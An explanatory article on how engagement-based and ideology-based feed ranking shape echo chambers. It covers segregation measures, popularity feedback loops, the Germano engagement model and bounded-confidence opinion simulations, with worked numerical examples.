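# Popularity-Weighted and Ideology-Aware Feed Ranking: How Each Shapes Echo Chambers

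## How feeds are ranked and how echo chambers are measured

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user. The simplest kind is chronological, showing posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Large platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) mostly rank posts instead, because far more are available than anyone has time to read. Popularity-weighted ranking orders posts by engagement, meaning their clicks, likes, shares and replies. Ideology-aware ranking uses the political leaning of the viewer, the author or the people who liked the post.

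Either kind of ranking might help to create echo chambers, groups whose members mostly see and interact with views like their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2001 that people online would form such groups by keeping to like-minded company. The writer Eli Pariser later coined the term "filter bubble" for the related fear that personalised recommendation would separate people by their views. Researchers still disagree about how common echo chambers are. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies, of which 76 supported the idea that social media contains echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results, and 26 gave little or no support. Much of the disagreement came from measurement. Studies that mapped who connects with whom usually found echo chambers, while surveys of everything people read and watch usually did not.

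### One feed request

X, for example, publishes the code for its "For You" feed, which starts personalising before it ranks any posts. According to X (2026), the system first gathers the inventory, the set of posts it could show the user. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the latter, a model condenses the user's past likes, replies and reposts into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts that match best. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

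Scoring comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, reads the user's engagement history and estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. As an invented example, suppose a like has weight 1 and a block has weight −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. A duller post with a 6% chance of a like and no chance of a block scores 0.06, so it ranks higher.

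The system lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, sorts the list and keeps the top few. The user's reactions then join the history that the model uses at the next request, creating the feedback loop that worries critics of personalised feeds. People also tend to click items near the top of a list whatever they contain, a habit known as position bias, so part of what the model learns about a user reflects its own earlier rankings.

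Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, model the feedback loop between a recommender and its users in online shopping. The recommender scores every item for every user and shows the top k. The user picks from that list with a fixed probability and otherwise picks independently. The recommender periodically retrains on all purchases so far. Starting from the Amazon purchase records of 2,191 people, the loop broadened what individual shoppers bought but concentrated total purchases on fewer items. In shopping, at least, diversity can therefore rise for each person while falling for the population, and the same may be true of political feeds.

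### A general score

Most of the ranking rules that researchers compare fit a simple formula:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × closeness to the viewer

The closeness of two people's politics can be measured by placing their positions on a line from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) defines closeness as one minus half the distance between the two positions, which gives 1 for identical positions and 0 for opposite extremes.

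For a viewer at +0.6, post A is on the other side of the ideological scale, at −0.6, and has a closeness score of 0.4. Post B is at the viewer's own position and has a closeness score of 1.0. Post A is more popular, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 for post B.

- With w₂ = 0, the ranking is purely popularity-weighted. Post A comes first, for this viewer and for everyone else with the same inventory.
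- With w₁ = 0, the rule is proximity ranking, the ideology-aware ranking that favours posts close to the viewer's own position. Post B comes first for this viewer, and post A for a viewer at −0.6.
- With both weights positive, the ranking is mixed. Post A wins only if w₁ is more than 1.2 times w₂. At equal weights B edges ahead, 1.4 to 1.3, and the two viewers see different posts at the top.

Ideology-aware ranking can also favour distance, since a negative w₂ moves the other side's posts up the feed. Bridging ranking favours posts that people in opposing camps approve of. No choice of weights in the formula can produce it, so it needs a different popularity term. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) built one version by ranking each post on its likes from members of the party opposed to its author's, so a Republican's post with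 100 Republican likes and no Democratic ones scores zero.

Real feeds rarely contain an explicit political term, and the formula that X describes has none. But the model behind it learns from each user's history, so if a user has liked mostly conservative posts, it will tend to predict a high chance that they will like the next one. Personalised engagement ranking, which orders posts by the engagement predicted for each viewer, can therefore behave as if w₂ were positive even though no engineer set it.

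The weights also change, so a measurement of a live feed reflects the weights in use at the time. When Twitter released an earlier formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted a high weight on predicted negative feedback and reported that the company had already changed the file once since publishing it. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to republish the new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

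### Inventory, exposure, engagement and belief

Ranking directly affects only what the platform shows a user. This is easy to confuse with what the inventory holds, what the user engages with, and what the user comes to believe.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, followed political news from inventory to engagement during the 2020 US election, using aggregated data on 208 million users. Ideological segregation, the degree to which liberal and conservative audiences get different news, was high in the inventory and increased in what users saw and then in what they engaged with. Ranking doesn't determine the starting level, since the inventory depends on users' existing friends, pages and groups. Earlier research by Facebook (2015) made a similar separation between inventory and ranking. It found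 that most people had friends with opposing politics and that the feed surfaced content only slightly more aligned with the user's own ideology.

Researchers disagree about how much ranking adds to segregation, and the disagreement centers on the unit of measurement. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, points out that counting by website hides segregation because it lumps a site's liberal and conservative pages together. When he analyzes the same data by individual web page, the inventory already looks more segregated, and he finds no meaningful rise after ranking in the sample as a whole. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking still raises segregation for links shared by users and Facebook pages, but lowers it substantially for links in Facebook groups. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the rise and the fall can cancel out in the total.

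Studies can also measure whether feeds change beliefs. In autumn 2020, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 consenting Facebook users, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For a randomly chosen group, Facebook down-ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Like-minded sources fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, against 53.7% in the control group. Total engagement with those sources also fell because there was less to engage with, but these users were more likely than the control group to react to each like-minded post they saw. The engagement rate alone would suggest a step towards echo chambers, even though exposure to like-minded sources fell. The experiment found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, and the data were precise enough to rule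 out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

### Terms that sound alike

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like them. It is a property of a network, so it can be strong even among users whose feeds are quite varied, if the platform fills those feeds with posts from strangers.

Exposure diversity is the range of political positions in a user's feed. Cross-cutting exposure is a narrower measure that covers only content from the opposing side. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, the share of content from like-minded sources was 17.5 percentage points lower in the treated group than in the control group. The share from cross-cutting sources was 7.2 points higher, and the share from sources that were neither was 10.3 points higher. The feeds therefore became less partisan with only a modest increase in content from the opposing side.

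Researchers also have to choose how much like-minded content makes an echo chamber. In the same team's data on Facebook's US users, 20.6% got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources, and about 51% got more than half. Some philosophers would accept neither figure as the share of users in an echo chamber. C. Thi Nguyen, whom Hartmann and colleagues discuss, holds that an echo chamber exists only where a group has actively discredited outside voices, which counting posts cannot detect.

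Opinion polarization is how far apart people's positions are. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measure it as the variance of opinions and distinguish it from extremization, the average distance from neutral. If everyone has an opinion of +0.8, extremization is 0.8 and polarization is zero. If half have an opinion of +0.8 and half −0.8, extremization is still 0.8, but polarization is 0.64.

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Voters of two parties can like each other far less than they did ten years ago even if their views on tax haven't changed.

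These quantities can also change at different times. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) track three indices in a simulated network: how uniform the opinions around each user are, how far the follow network has split into like-minded clusters, and how far opinions across the whole population have split into camps. Their agents follow a bounded-confidence model, in which people move only towards views near their own. Under some recommendation rules, the network segregates well before opinions diverge, so an opinion survey at that point would show little polarization even though the network had already segregated.

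### The E-I index

The most common simple measure of segregation in a network is the E-I index, which goes back to David Krackhardt and Robert Stern in 1988. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter, writes it as

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

where E counts external ties, between groups, and I counts internal ties, within them. A value of −1 means that no tie crosses the divide, and +1 means that every tie does. Suppose a sample of 100 follows contains 8 that cross party lines and 92 that stay inside a party. Then E-I = (8 − 92) / (8 + 92) = −84/100 = −0.84.

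That doesn't necessarily indicate severe segregation. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that the index ignores group sizes, so a score of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that people mix at random. If one of two parties makes up a share f of users and everyone picks contacts at random, a tie joins two members of that party with probability f² and two members of the other with probability (1 − f)². The expected share of same-party ties is therefore f² + (1 − f)², which gives an expected E-I of −(2f − 1)². This is zero only when the parties are equal in size.

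One remedy is the Coleman index, which *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) uses in its study of school friendships. When same-group ties are more common than chance would produce, the index is the excess over the chance level divided by the largest possible excess. The table shows the index for four populations with the same 92% share of same-party follows, assuming that everyone has the same number of ties.

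| Larger party's share of users | Same-party ties expected by chance | E-I expected by chance | Coleman index at 92% same-party ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 58% | −0.16 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.64 | 0.56 |
| 96% | 92% | −0.85 | about 0 |

On a platform where 96% of users back one party, the E-I would be −0.84 if users chose their ties without regard to party. The assumption that users have equal numbers of ties also matters, since members of a larger group often have more ties each. Eminente and colleagues give an example with a 20% minority in which the simple baseline yields 0.67 when the true preference is 0.60. They prefer a baseline built from the ties each group actually has.

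Correcting for chance does not show what caused the separation. The same authors simulated a school of 60 pupils who had no racial preference but preferred friends of their own gender. One racial group was mostly girls and the other mostly boys. Cross-race friendships fell to 23% of the total, against 49% expected by chance. Similarly, a feed that sorts users by hobby could also sort them by party if, for example, people who like hunting videos mostly vote one way.

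Measurements of echo chambers also depend on which ties they count. Follows roughly describe the inventory, while likes and reposts describe engagement. Törnberg and colleagues compute their E-I index from likes and comments. A study in the review by Hartmann and colleagues found that Catalan members of parliament on Twitter formed separate communities in one network of ties between them but not in their retweets. Another study, of the Chinese platform Weibo, found that reposting promoted polarization while commenting encouraged consensus.

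### What simulations, audits and field experiments can establish

Data from a live platform rarely show what effect the ranking had, because users' choices, the platform's design and the shape of the network all vary together. In a simulation, researchers can change the ranking rule and hold everything else fixed. They can also run it for as long as they like and see how many small interactions add up, which Törnberg and colleagues argue is impossible with randomised trials on individual users. However, every result depends on an assumption about how people react to what they see. A simulation can therefore show that a rule is able to produce echo chambers under stated conditions, but not that Facebook's rule does.

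Researchers audit real platforms by running sock puppets (test accounts that behave like a certain kind of user) or by comparing volunteers' feeds. They sometimes summarise the difference as an amplification ratio, which is a post's reach in the ranked feed relative to a chronological one. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) says that audits mostly look for distortions and disparities in what a platform delivers to different users. It also describes two audits of TikTok around a presidential election that reached different results. In one, established accounts drifted towards their own side; in the other, TikTok pushed right-leaning videos even to accounts that had started with left-leaning ones. Audits cannot show whether a feed changed anyone's mind.

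Field experiments, which change the feeds of randomly chosen people and survey them afterwards, provide the best available evidence that ranking caused a difference. Nyhan and colleagues note that a three-month experiment cannot capture the effect of years on Facebook. They also note that reducing like-minded content, which is all they did for ethical reasons, may not have the opposite effect of increasing it. Results from other studies are mixed. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) cites work in which exposure to opposing views lowered affective polarization, as well as large platform experiments that found little change in attitudes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites experiments in which moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity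 up or down the feed changed affective polarization.

One plausible reason for the difference is which posts each experiment targeted. Nyhan's team demoted all posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical ones such as holiday photos, and political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. An experiment that targets hostile political posts changes far less of the feed but focuses on the posts most likely to matter.

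## Ranking by popularity

Ranking by popularity alone ignores the viewer's politics, which makes it look neutral. But it creates a feedback loop, because the clicks it counts depend partly on its earlier rankings.

A popularity ranking moves a new post up after it gets a few clicks, some of them by luck. People start reading at the top, so more of them notice the post, and some who would have missed it further down click on it. The ranking counts those clicks too and keeps the post high. According to *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024), this loop makes past rankings appear, in the data, to match users' tastes better than they did.

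Position bias drives the loop. The same paper defines it as the probability that a user notices an item at rank k, and models it as proportional to k^−β, so a larger β means a steeper drop. With β = 1, users are a tenth as likely to notice the tenth item as the first. Other researchers assume a fixed ratio between the click probabilities of neighbouring ranks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* measured that ratio at 1.09 among people choosing news articles, so the first of ten items is about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the last, all else equal.

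Suppose two posts are equally appealing and the upper slot draws twice as many clicks as the lower one. After five clicks, one post leads 3 to 2 by luck. If it keeps the upper slot for the next 300 clicks, it will lead by roughly 203 to 102, so a one-click lead will have grown to about a hundred. The leader's share of clicks won't grow past two-thirds, because that is the share the upper slot draws.

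If the feed also displays like counts, popular posts can gain a further advantage, since people may take popularity as a sign of quality. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) points out that this advantage can persist even after a platform corrects for position. The loop also persists when the score mixes popularity with other features, as long as popularity has some weight.

### The same songs in eight worlds

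The classic evidence comes from a music experiment in Salganik, Dodds and Watts's 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment produced eight parallel histories instead of the single history a real feed has.

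Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose without seeing download counts. Success was also less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid, in random order, with download counts beside them. The second listed them in a single column from most to least downloaded, much like a popularity-ranked feed, and both inequality and unpredictability rose further.

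Twenty years later, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They compared two predictors of a song's later success, its share of downloads among the first 30 people in that world and its appeal to people who saw no counts. Early downloads were the better predictor only when songs were sorted by popularity, not when the counts were shown without sorting. When the team repeated the design with AI agents, the agents followed the crowd far more than humans had, which is a reason for caution about simulations that use such agents in place of users.

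Other experiments have found similar effects outside music. The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reproduces the summary of a randomised trial on a social news site, in which positive prior ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct unfairly negative ratings, so herding mainly raised ratings.

Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, had 1,008 people choose small pixel images from a changing collection, edit them and add the results back. When participants could see how often others had picked each image, the collections became less diverse and success became more unequal. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 with this information and 0.61 without it, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). Participants also edited more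 cautiously, an early sign that creators adapt to what popularity rewards.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the design to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten worlds, participants saw a red or blue font showing which party had so far been more likely to agree. The gap between the parties was more than twice as large in these worlds as in the two without that cue. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. The first ten participants' answers predicted the later party split (a correlation of 0.67) much better than opinions in the worlds without the cue did (0.18).

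Macy's participants saw a party signal, not a ranked list. The team chose issues on which people had few settled views, so the result is weak evidence about abortion or gun control, where opinions are old and firm. It applies better to new controversies, where the first few vocal people on each side may determine which position that side takes.

### When early luck lasts

Popularity doesn't always diverge from quality. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity of songs in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed that experiment and five others and found that the better options were recovering in all six, but the trials had ended too soon. In his own longer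 experiment, the better option won every time.

His explanation depends on how strongly people respond to a majority. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% choose A. A's overall share falls to 75%, the following group feels less pressure to choose it, and B eventually overtakes A. For A to stay ahead, people must choose it at least as often as their predecessors did.

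In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) identify a condition under which the worse of two options can stay ahead permanently, which is called lock-in. Let d be the gap between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and M the jump in an option's chances when it goes from just behind to just ahead. Lock-in can happen if M is larger than d. In data from three experiments on politics, factual questions and taste, this rule correctly predicted most cases of lock-in, and lock-in was rare where M was smaller.

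A popularity-ranked list has such a jump, because a lead of one click is enough to swap two posts. Suppose 55% of people would pick the better of two neighbouring posts if both were equally visible. The worse post can stay on top only if the upper slot is more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely to get a click as the lower slot. At the measured ratio of 1.09, the better post moves back up. If the split were 51 to 49, the threshold would be only 1.04, and the worse post could stay on top. Luck should therefore matter most among posts of nearly equal appeal, which fits the music experiments.

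That calculation applies to neighbouring posts when users can see both. Van de Rijt's result likewise assumes that people have free access to unpopular options. That assumption often fails in feeds, since few users scroll far enough to give the 500th post a chance to recover.

### One list for 60 left and 40 right users

The effect of popularity ranking on political exposure is easiest to see in an example with two groups. Suppose a platform has 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning users, and each side has five equally appealing posts. Each user clicks once, choosing a post from their own side 80% of the time.

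| | Clicks on left posts | Clicks on right posts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 left users | 48 | 12 |
| 40 right users | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 56 | 44 |

Left posts average 11.2 clicks each and right posts 8.8. This modest lead puts all five left posts above all five right ones in a single popularity list. The 60 left users therefore see posts from their own side first, while the 40 right users see opposing posts first.

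Position bias then widens the gap. If each step up the list makes a click 1.09 times as likely, about 63 of the next 100 clicks go to left posts and 37 to right posts. The same list raises cross-cutting engagement from 20% to 28% of clicks for right users, who are the minority, and lowers it from 20% to 14% for left users, who are the majority.

Differences in activity can reverse the order. If each right user clicks *a* times as often as each left user, left posts initially get 48 + 8*a* clicks and right posts get 12 + 32*a*. Right posts lead when *a* is greater than 1.5, which is the ratio of the group sizes (60/40). At *a* = 2 they lead by 76 to 64 and rank first for everyone, including the 60 left users, who are still the majority. Making both groups more or less partisan doesn't change this threshold, provided that both prefer their own side to the same degree.

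*The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) also shows that under popularity ranking, a class of items can attract more clicks in total when it contains fewer items. With eight left posts and two right posts, the 56 left clicks give 7 to each left post, while the 44 right clicks give 22 to each right post. Both right posts go to the top, where they also attract users who click on whatever comes first. A smaller group that concentrates its clicks on a few posts can therefore rank above a larger group that spreads its clicks over many.

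A shared popularity list shows all users the same items, but not a balanced mix. It favours the largest or most active group and gives an extra advantage to a side that concentrates its clicks on a few items. On its own, it doesn't sort users into separate feeds.

Some researchers use "echo chamber" more loosely. Bar-Gill and Gandal (2017), in *Decoupling Search Topic and Popularity Ranking*, observed 1,846 people browsing about 1,600 TED talks and treated heavy reliance on popularity sorting as a sign of echo-chamber risk because it leads people to less diverse content. The concern about diversity is fair, but if everyone watches the same twenty talks, the audience becomes more uniform without splitting into like-minded groups.

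### Why extreme posts rise

The example so far counts only clicks. Real platforms also reward likes, shares and comments, and people with extreme views supply more of these than moderates do. The rate of liking and sharing is U-shaped across the political spectrum. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* found that about half of the users at either extreme liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30–40% of the others.

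*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) cites similar evidence from live platforms. In data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, shares of political news clustered towards the two ends of the ideological spectrum, while shares of sport and entertainment news did not. This contrast suggests that the more extreme users were readier to share political news, rather than that Facebook's users were simply divided into two extreme camps. Another study the paper cites found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares.

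Suppose a moderate post gets 50 clicks and 15 likes, and an extreme post gets 40 clicks and 20 likes. If only clicks count, the moderate post ranks first. If a click is worth one point and a like is worth five, the extreme post leads 140 to 125. It ranks first whenever a like is worth more than two clicks, even though more people chose to read the moderate post.

### The theory of Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio

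Germano and colleagues model this mechanism formally. Users want to learn an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a private estimate, and each news item also contains an estimate. Both sets of estimates follow bell curves centred on the truth. A benchmark near the middle divides users and items into two sides, which can represent left and right.

Users arrive one at a time and see a ranked list. They can tell which side an item is on but must click to learn how extreme it is. Most prefer their own side, some prefer the other, and some follow only the ranking. Each step up the list makes a click β times as likely, with β between 1 and 2.

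After clicking on an item, a user may "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if the item's estimate is close to the user's own and the user is an active type. In the simplest version of the paper's formula, the chance of being active is zero at the benchmark, 39% at one standard deviation from it and 86% at two. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity and a click with a highlight adds 1 + η, so the parameter η (eta) sets how much the platform rewards likes and shares over plain reading.

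Over many users, the share of clicks going to items with estimate y is approximately proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of items at y and μ(y) is how many highlights such an item tends to attract. With η = 0, clicks follow supply and pile up around the truth. As η grows, μ(y) takes over. It is small in the middle, where users rarely highlight, so the single hump of clicks splits into two, one on each side.

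The model then gives three results for a rise in η:

- Engagement, the total number of clicks and highlights, increases.
- Misinformation, the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, increases. In the simulations it rose from 2.4 to 3.6 as η went from 0 to 100.
- Polarization, the gap between the average item clicked by each side, increases. It rose from 1.8 to 2.8 in the same simulations.

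Every user in this version sees the same ranking, but it can still widen the gap between what the two sides read, because each side finds more extreme versions of its own position near the top. Users also see more extreme items from the other side, which may lead them to overestimate how extreme their opponents are.

A platform that seeks only to maximise engagement would choose a very high η, while a value near zero would be best for users. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each highlight to narrow the gap between the two values. They also consider personalisation that gives less weight to clicks and highlights from the other side, which raises engagement and polarization further but has little effect on misinformation.

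The result depends on the U-shape. If moderates highlight as readily as extremists, raising η still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarization, because most users, and so most highlights, are near the middle. Rewarding likes may therefore be harmless for cooking videos but harmful for election news on the same platform.

The misinformation result also needs the truth to lie close to the political midpoint. That is often false, because one side may be nearer the truth on a factual question. The paper acknowledges that large asymmetries may change its results. The polarization result seems safer, but it concerns what people read, and the model doesn't track how their beliefs change. The proofs also rely on an approximately linear relation between popularity and rank, which the simulations support.

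To test the theory, the paper uses Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018, which gave much more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely to describe themselves as non-moderate, relative to those who didn't, from a starting level of 36%. Their affective polarization rose by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The paper's text gives 0.9, which contradicts its table. In the United States, Facebook users became about 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other platforms, from a level of 19%.

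These comparisons are suggestive, but they can't isolate the effect of rewarding likes, because the Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook and the update also increased personalisation. The 2020 Facebook experiments found no such shift in attitudes. But they were short, and Germano and colleagues point out that changing the feeds of a small fraction of users can miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes.

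### Popular with whom?

"Popular" can mean popular across the whole platform or popular among the accounts a user follows. The choice affects which posts are considered for the feed and whose clicks count toward a post's popularity.

Suppose a right-leaning user on the platform with 60 left and 40 right users follows eight right-leaning accounts and two left-leaning ones. Ranking the whole platform's posts by everyone's clicks puts left posts on top. If the feed shows only posts from followed accounts, and each account has posted once, the user sees eight right posts and two left ones. Ranking these by everyone's clicks still puts the two left posts first, but the follow network has already limited the feed so that 80% of it comes from the user's own side.

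Counting only the clicks of followed accounts changes the order too. In the original example of ten posts, five from each side, the ten followed accounts give right posts 6.8 clicks on average and left posts 3.2, so right posts take the top five places. A left-leaning user with the mirror-image network gets the opposite order. Neither score contains a term for politics, yet each user sees their own side first. In a network with strong homophily, ranking by popularity among followed accounts can produce much the same order as proximity ranking.

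Facebook's 2018 update fell between the two, applying a multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5 to content and reactions from people who weren't the user's friends. In the example, right posts would move to the top only if each click from the 90 other users counted for less than about 0.23 of a followed account's click. Giving strangers' reactions less weight can therefore still leave the majority's posts on top if enough strangers react, though most posts on a real platform never reach that many people. When only ten people's clicks count, one or two early clicks can also reorder the whole list.

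## Ranking by ideological proximity

Proximity ranking gives each viewer a different feed, unlike a shared popularity list. If the inventory is large, left-leaning users see mostly left-leaning posts and right-leaning users mostly right-leaning ones, so the ranking rule itself reduces exposure diversity. It is harder to say whether such a feed also changes opinions or splits the follow network. Most of the evidence on pure proximity ranking comes from models.

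*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann et al., 2025) reviews the field behind these models, the study of how public opinion emerges as individuals influence one another. The two mechanisms it lists that matter most here are assimilation, which means moving towards the views one meets, and similarity bias, which means responding mainly to views already close to one's own. Bounded-confidence models combine the two.

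### One update in a bounded-confidence model

Each user has a position x between −1 and +1 and a tolerance ε (epsilon). The user ignores every post further away than ε, averages the rest, and moves part of the way towards that average. The influence parameter α (alpha) sets how far:

new position = x + α × (average of posts within ε of x, minus x)

Suppose a user at 0.1 has a tolerance of 0.45 and an influence of 0.5, and sees posts at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.9. The post at 0.9 is 0.8 away, so the user ignores it. The other two average 0.15, which is 0.05 to the right of the user. The user moves half that distance, to 0.125.

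The cut-off is abrupt. If the third post had been at 0.54 instead of 0.9, it would have counted in full and moved the user to 0.19, but at 0.56 it would have had no effect. Real people probably lose interest more gradually, so results that depend on the exact tolerance deserve some suspicion.

Nobody in this model moves away from a view they dislike. As long as α is no greater than 1, the user ends up between their old position and the average of the posts they took seriously, so the population can't become more extreme than it was at the start. "Polarization" here means that people bunch into separate camps, which a variance measure can miss. Opinions spread evenly from −1 to +1 have a variance of 0.33, but if they gather into two tight camps at −0.5 and +0.5, the variance falls to 0.25. The population would then count as less polarized by the variance measure that Safarpoor Dehkordi and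 colleagues use.

### Why the closest posts barely move anyone

In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, 500 agents start spread evenly over the scale. Each follows 15 others and also sees ten recommended posts at each step. An agent near the left edge, at −0.9, with a tolerance of 0.45 listens only to agents between −1 and −0.45. On average they are to its right, so they pull it towards the centre. The strength of the pull depends on the ten recommended posts.

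| Ten recommended posts | Posts within tolerance, out of 25 | Average pull towards the centre | Move at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 7 | 0.175 | 0.088 |
| Closest to the agent | about 14 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

The closest posts lie within about 0.02 of the agent, so a feed containing only those posts would hardly move it. But they all fall within its tolerance, so they dilute the influence of the four or so followed accounts that would otherwise have moved it.

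Agents in the middle of an evenly spread population hardly move under either feed, because the pulls from left and right cancel out. Movement starts at the edges, where agents drift inwards, bunch up and begin to attract their neighbours. Proximity ranking slows this process. On its own, it leaves people roughly where they were, whereas the common worry is that like-minded feeds push people to extremes.

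How long the effect lasts also depends on whether people in the model have fixed innate opinions. In *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2024) use a model in which each user's innate opinion keeps pulling them back, and the timeline works like extra ties between users. Removing those ties would undo the feed's effect. In a bounded-confidence model, people have no innate opinion to return to, so a camp that has formed usually stays.

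### How unfollowing hardens the clusters

Agents in the simulation also change whom they follow. At each step, there is a fixed chance that an agent unfollows one account whose latest post fell outside the agent's tolerance, then follows the author of a recommended post that fell within it.

Unfollowing an account can affect an agent's opinion later, even if the agent currently ignores that account. Suppose an agent at 0.1 follows someone at 0.6, who is just too far away to influence the agent. If that person later drifts to 0.5, their posts start to pull the agent to the right, unless the agent has already unfollowed them. Influence can also travel in chains, as when a person at 0.4 listens to people at 0 and 0.8 who are too far apart to listen to each other. Each unfollow may remove a link from such a chain.

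The recommender determines which account replaces the dropped one. About 40% of random pairs start out within 0.45 of each other, so ten random posts almost always include an acceptable one. Its author will be about 0.22 away on average, which is within the limit, but could later drift beyond it. With proximity ranking, the replacement will be about 0.01 away. Both replacements are closer than the dropped account, but proximity ranking makes the new neighbourhood much tighter.

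Zhao and colleagues cite the model in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that rapid changes in who follows whom can fragment a network even if people see random content.

### Five ways to order the same posts

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) holds the friendship network fixed to isolate the effect of the ordering. Its 100,000 simulated users each hold one of two opinions, A or B. When a user becomes active, they post their current opinion to their friends and read a timeline of up to 20 posts. They then adopt each opinion with a probability equal to its share of the timeline, so a user whose timeline has 30% A posts has a 30% chance of holding A afterwards.

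The posts come from a longer hidden list of what friends have posted. Perra and Rocha compared five ways of filling the timeline from it:

- a random selection
- the oldest posts first
- the newest posts first, as in a chronological feed
- posts that match the user's current opinion first
- any of these orders, with some posts replaced by an opinion that the platform wants to promote, which they call nudging

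When A and B started equal, none of the first four orderings changed the overall shares of A and B. When A started at 20%, the random, oldest-first and newest-first feeds kept it near 20%. The preference-based feed cut it to between 6% and 9% by step 500, depending on the network, and most of the fall came in the first 200 steps.

A small example shows why. Suppose a user's hidden list has 30 posts, 6 for A and 24 for B.

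| Ordering | Chance that a B user switches to A | Chance that an A user switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 80% |
| Preference-based | 0% | 70% |

The preference-based feed can fill a B user's timeline entirely with B posts. An A user has only six A posts available, so the other 14 places go to B posts. The same rule can therefore shield the majority from all opposing posts but the minority from only a few. With a random feed, 80% of A users and 20% of B users switch sides. These numbers balance because there are four times as many B users, but with the preference-based feed, no B users switch.

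The minority never disappeared, though, even when it started at 1%. Where enough A users are friends with one another, their posts fill each other's timelines, and they become just as protected from persuasion.

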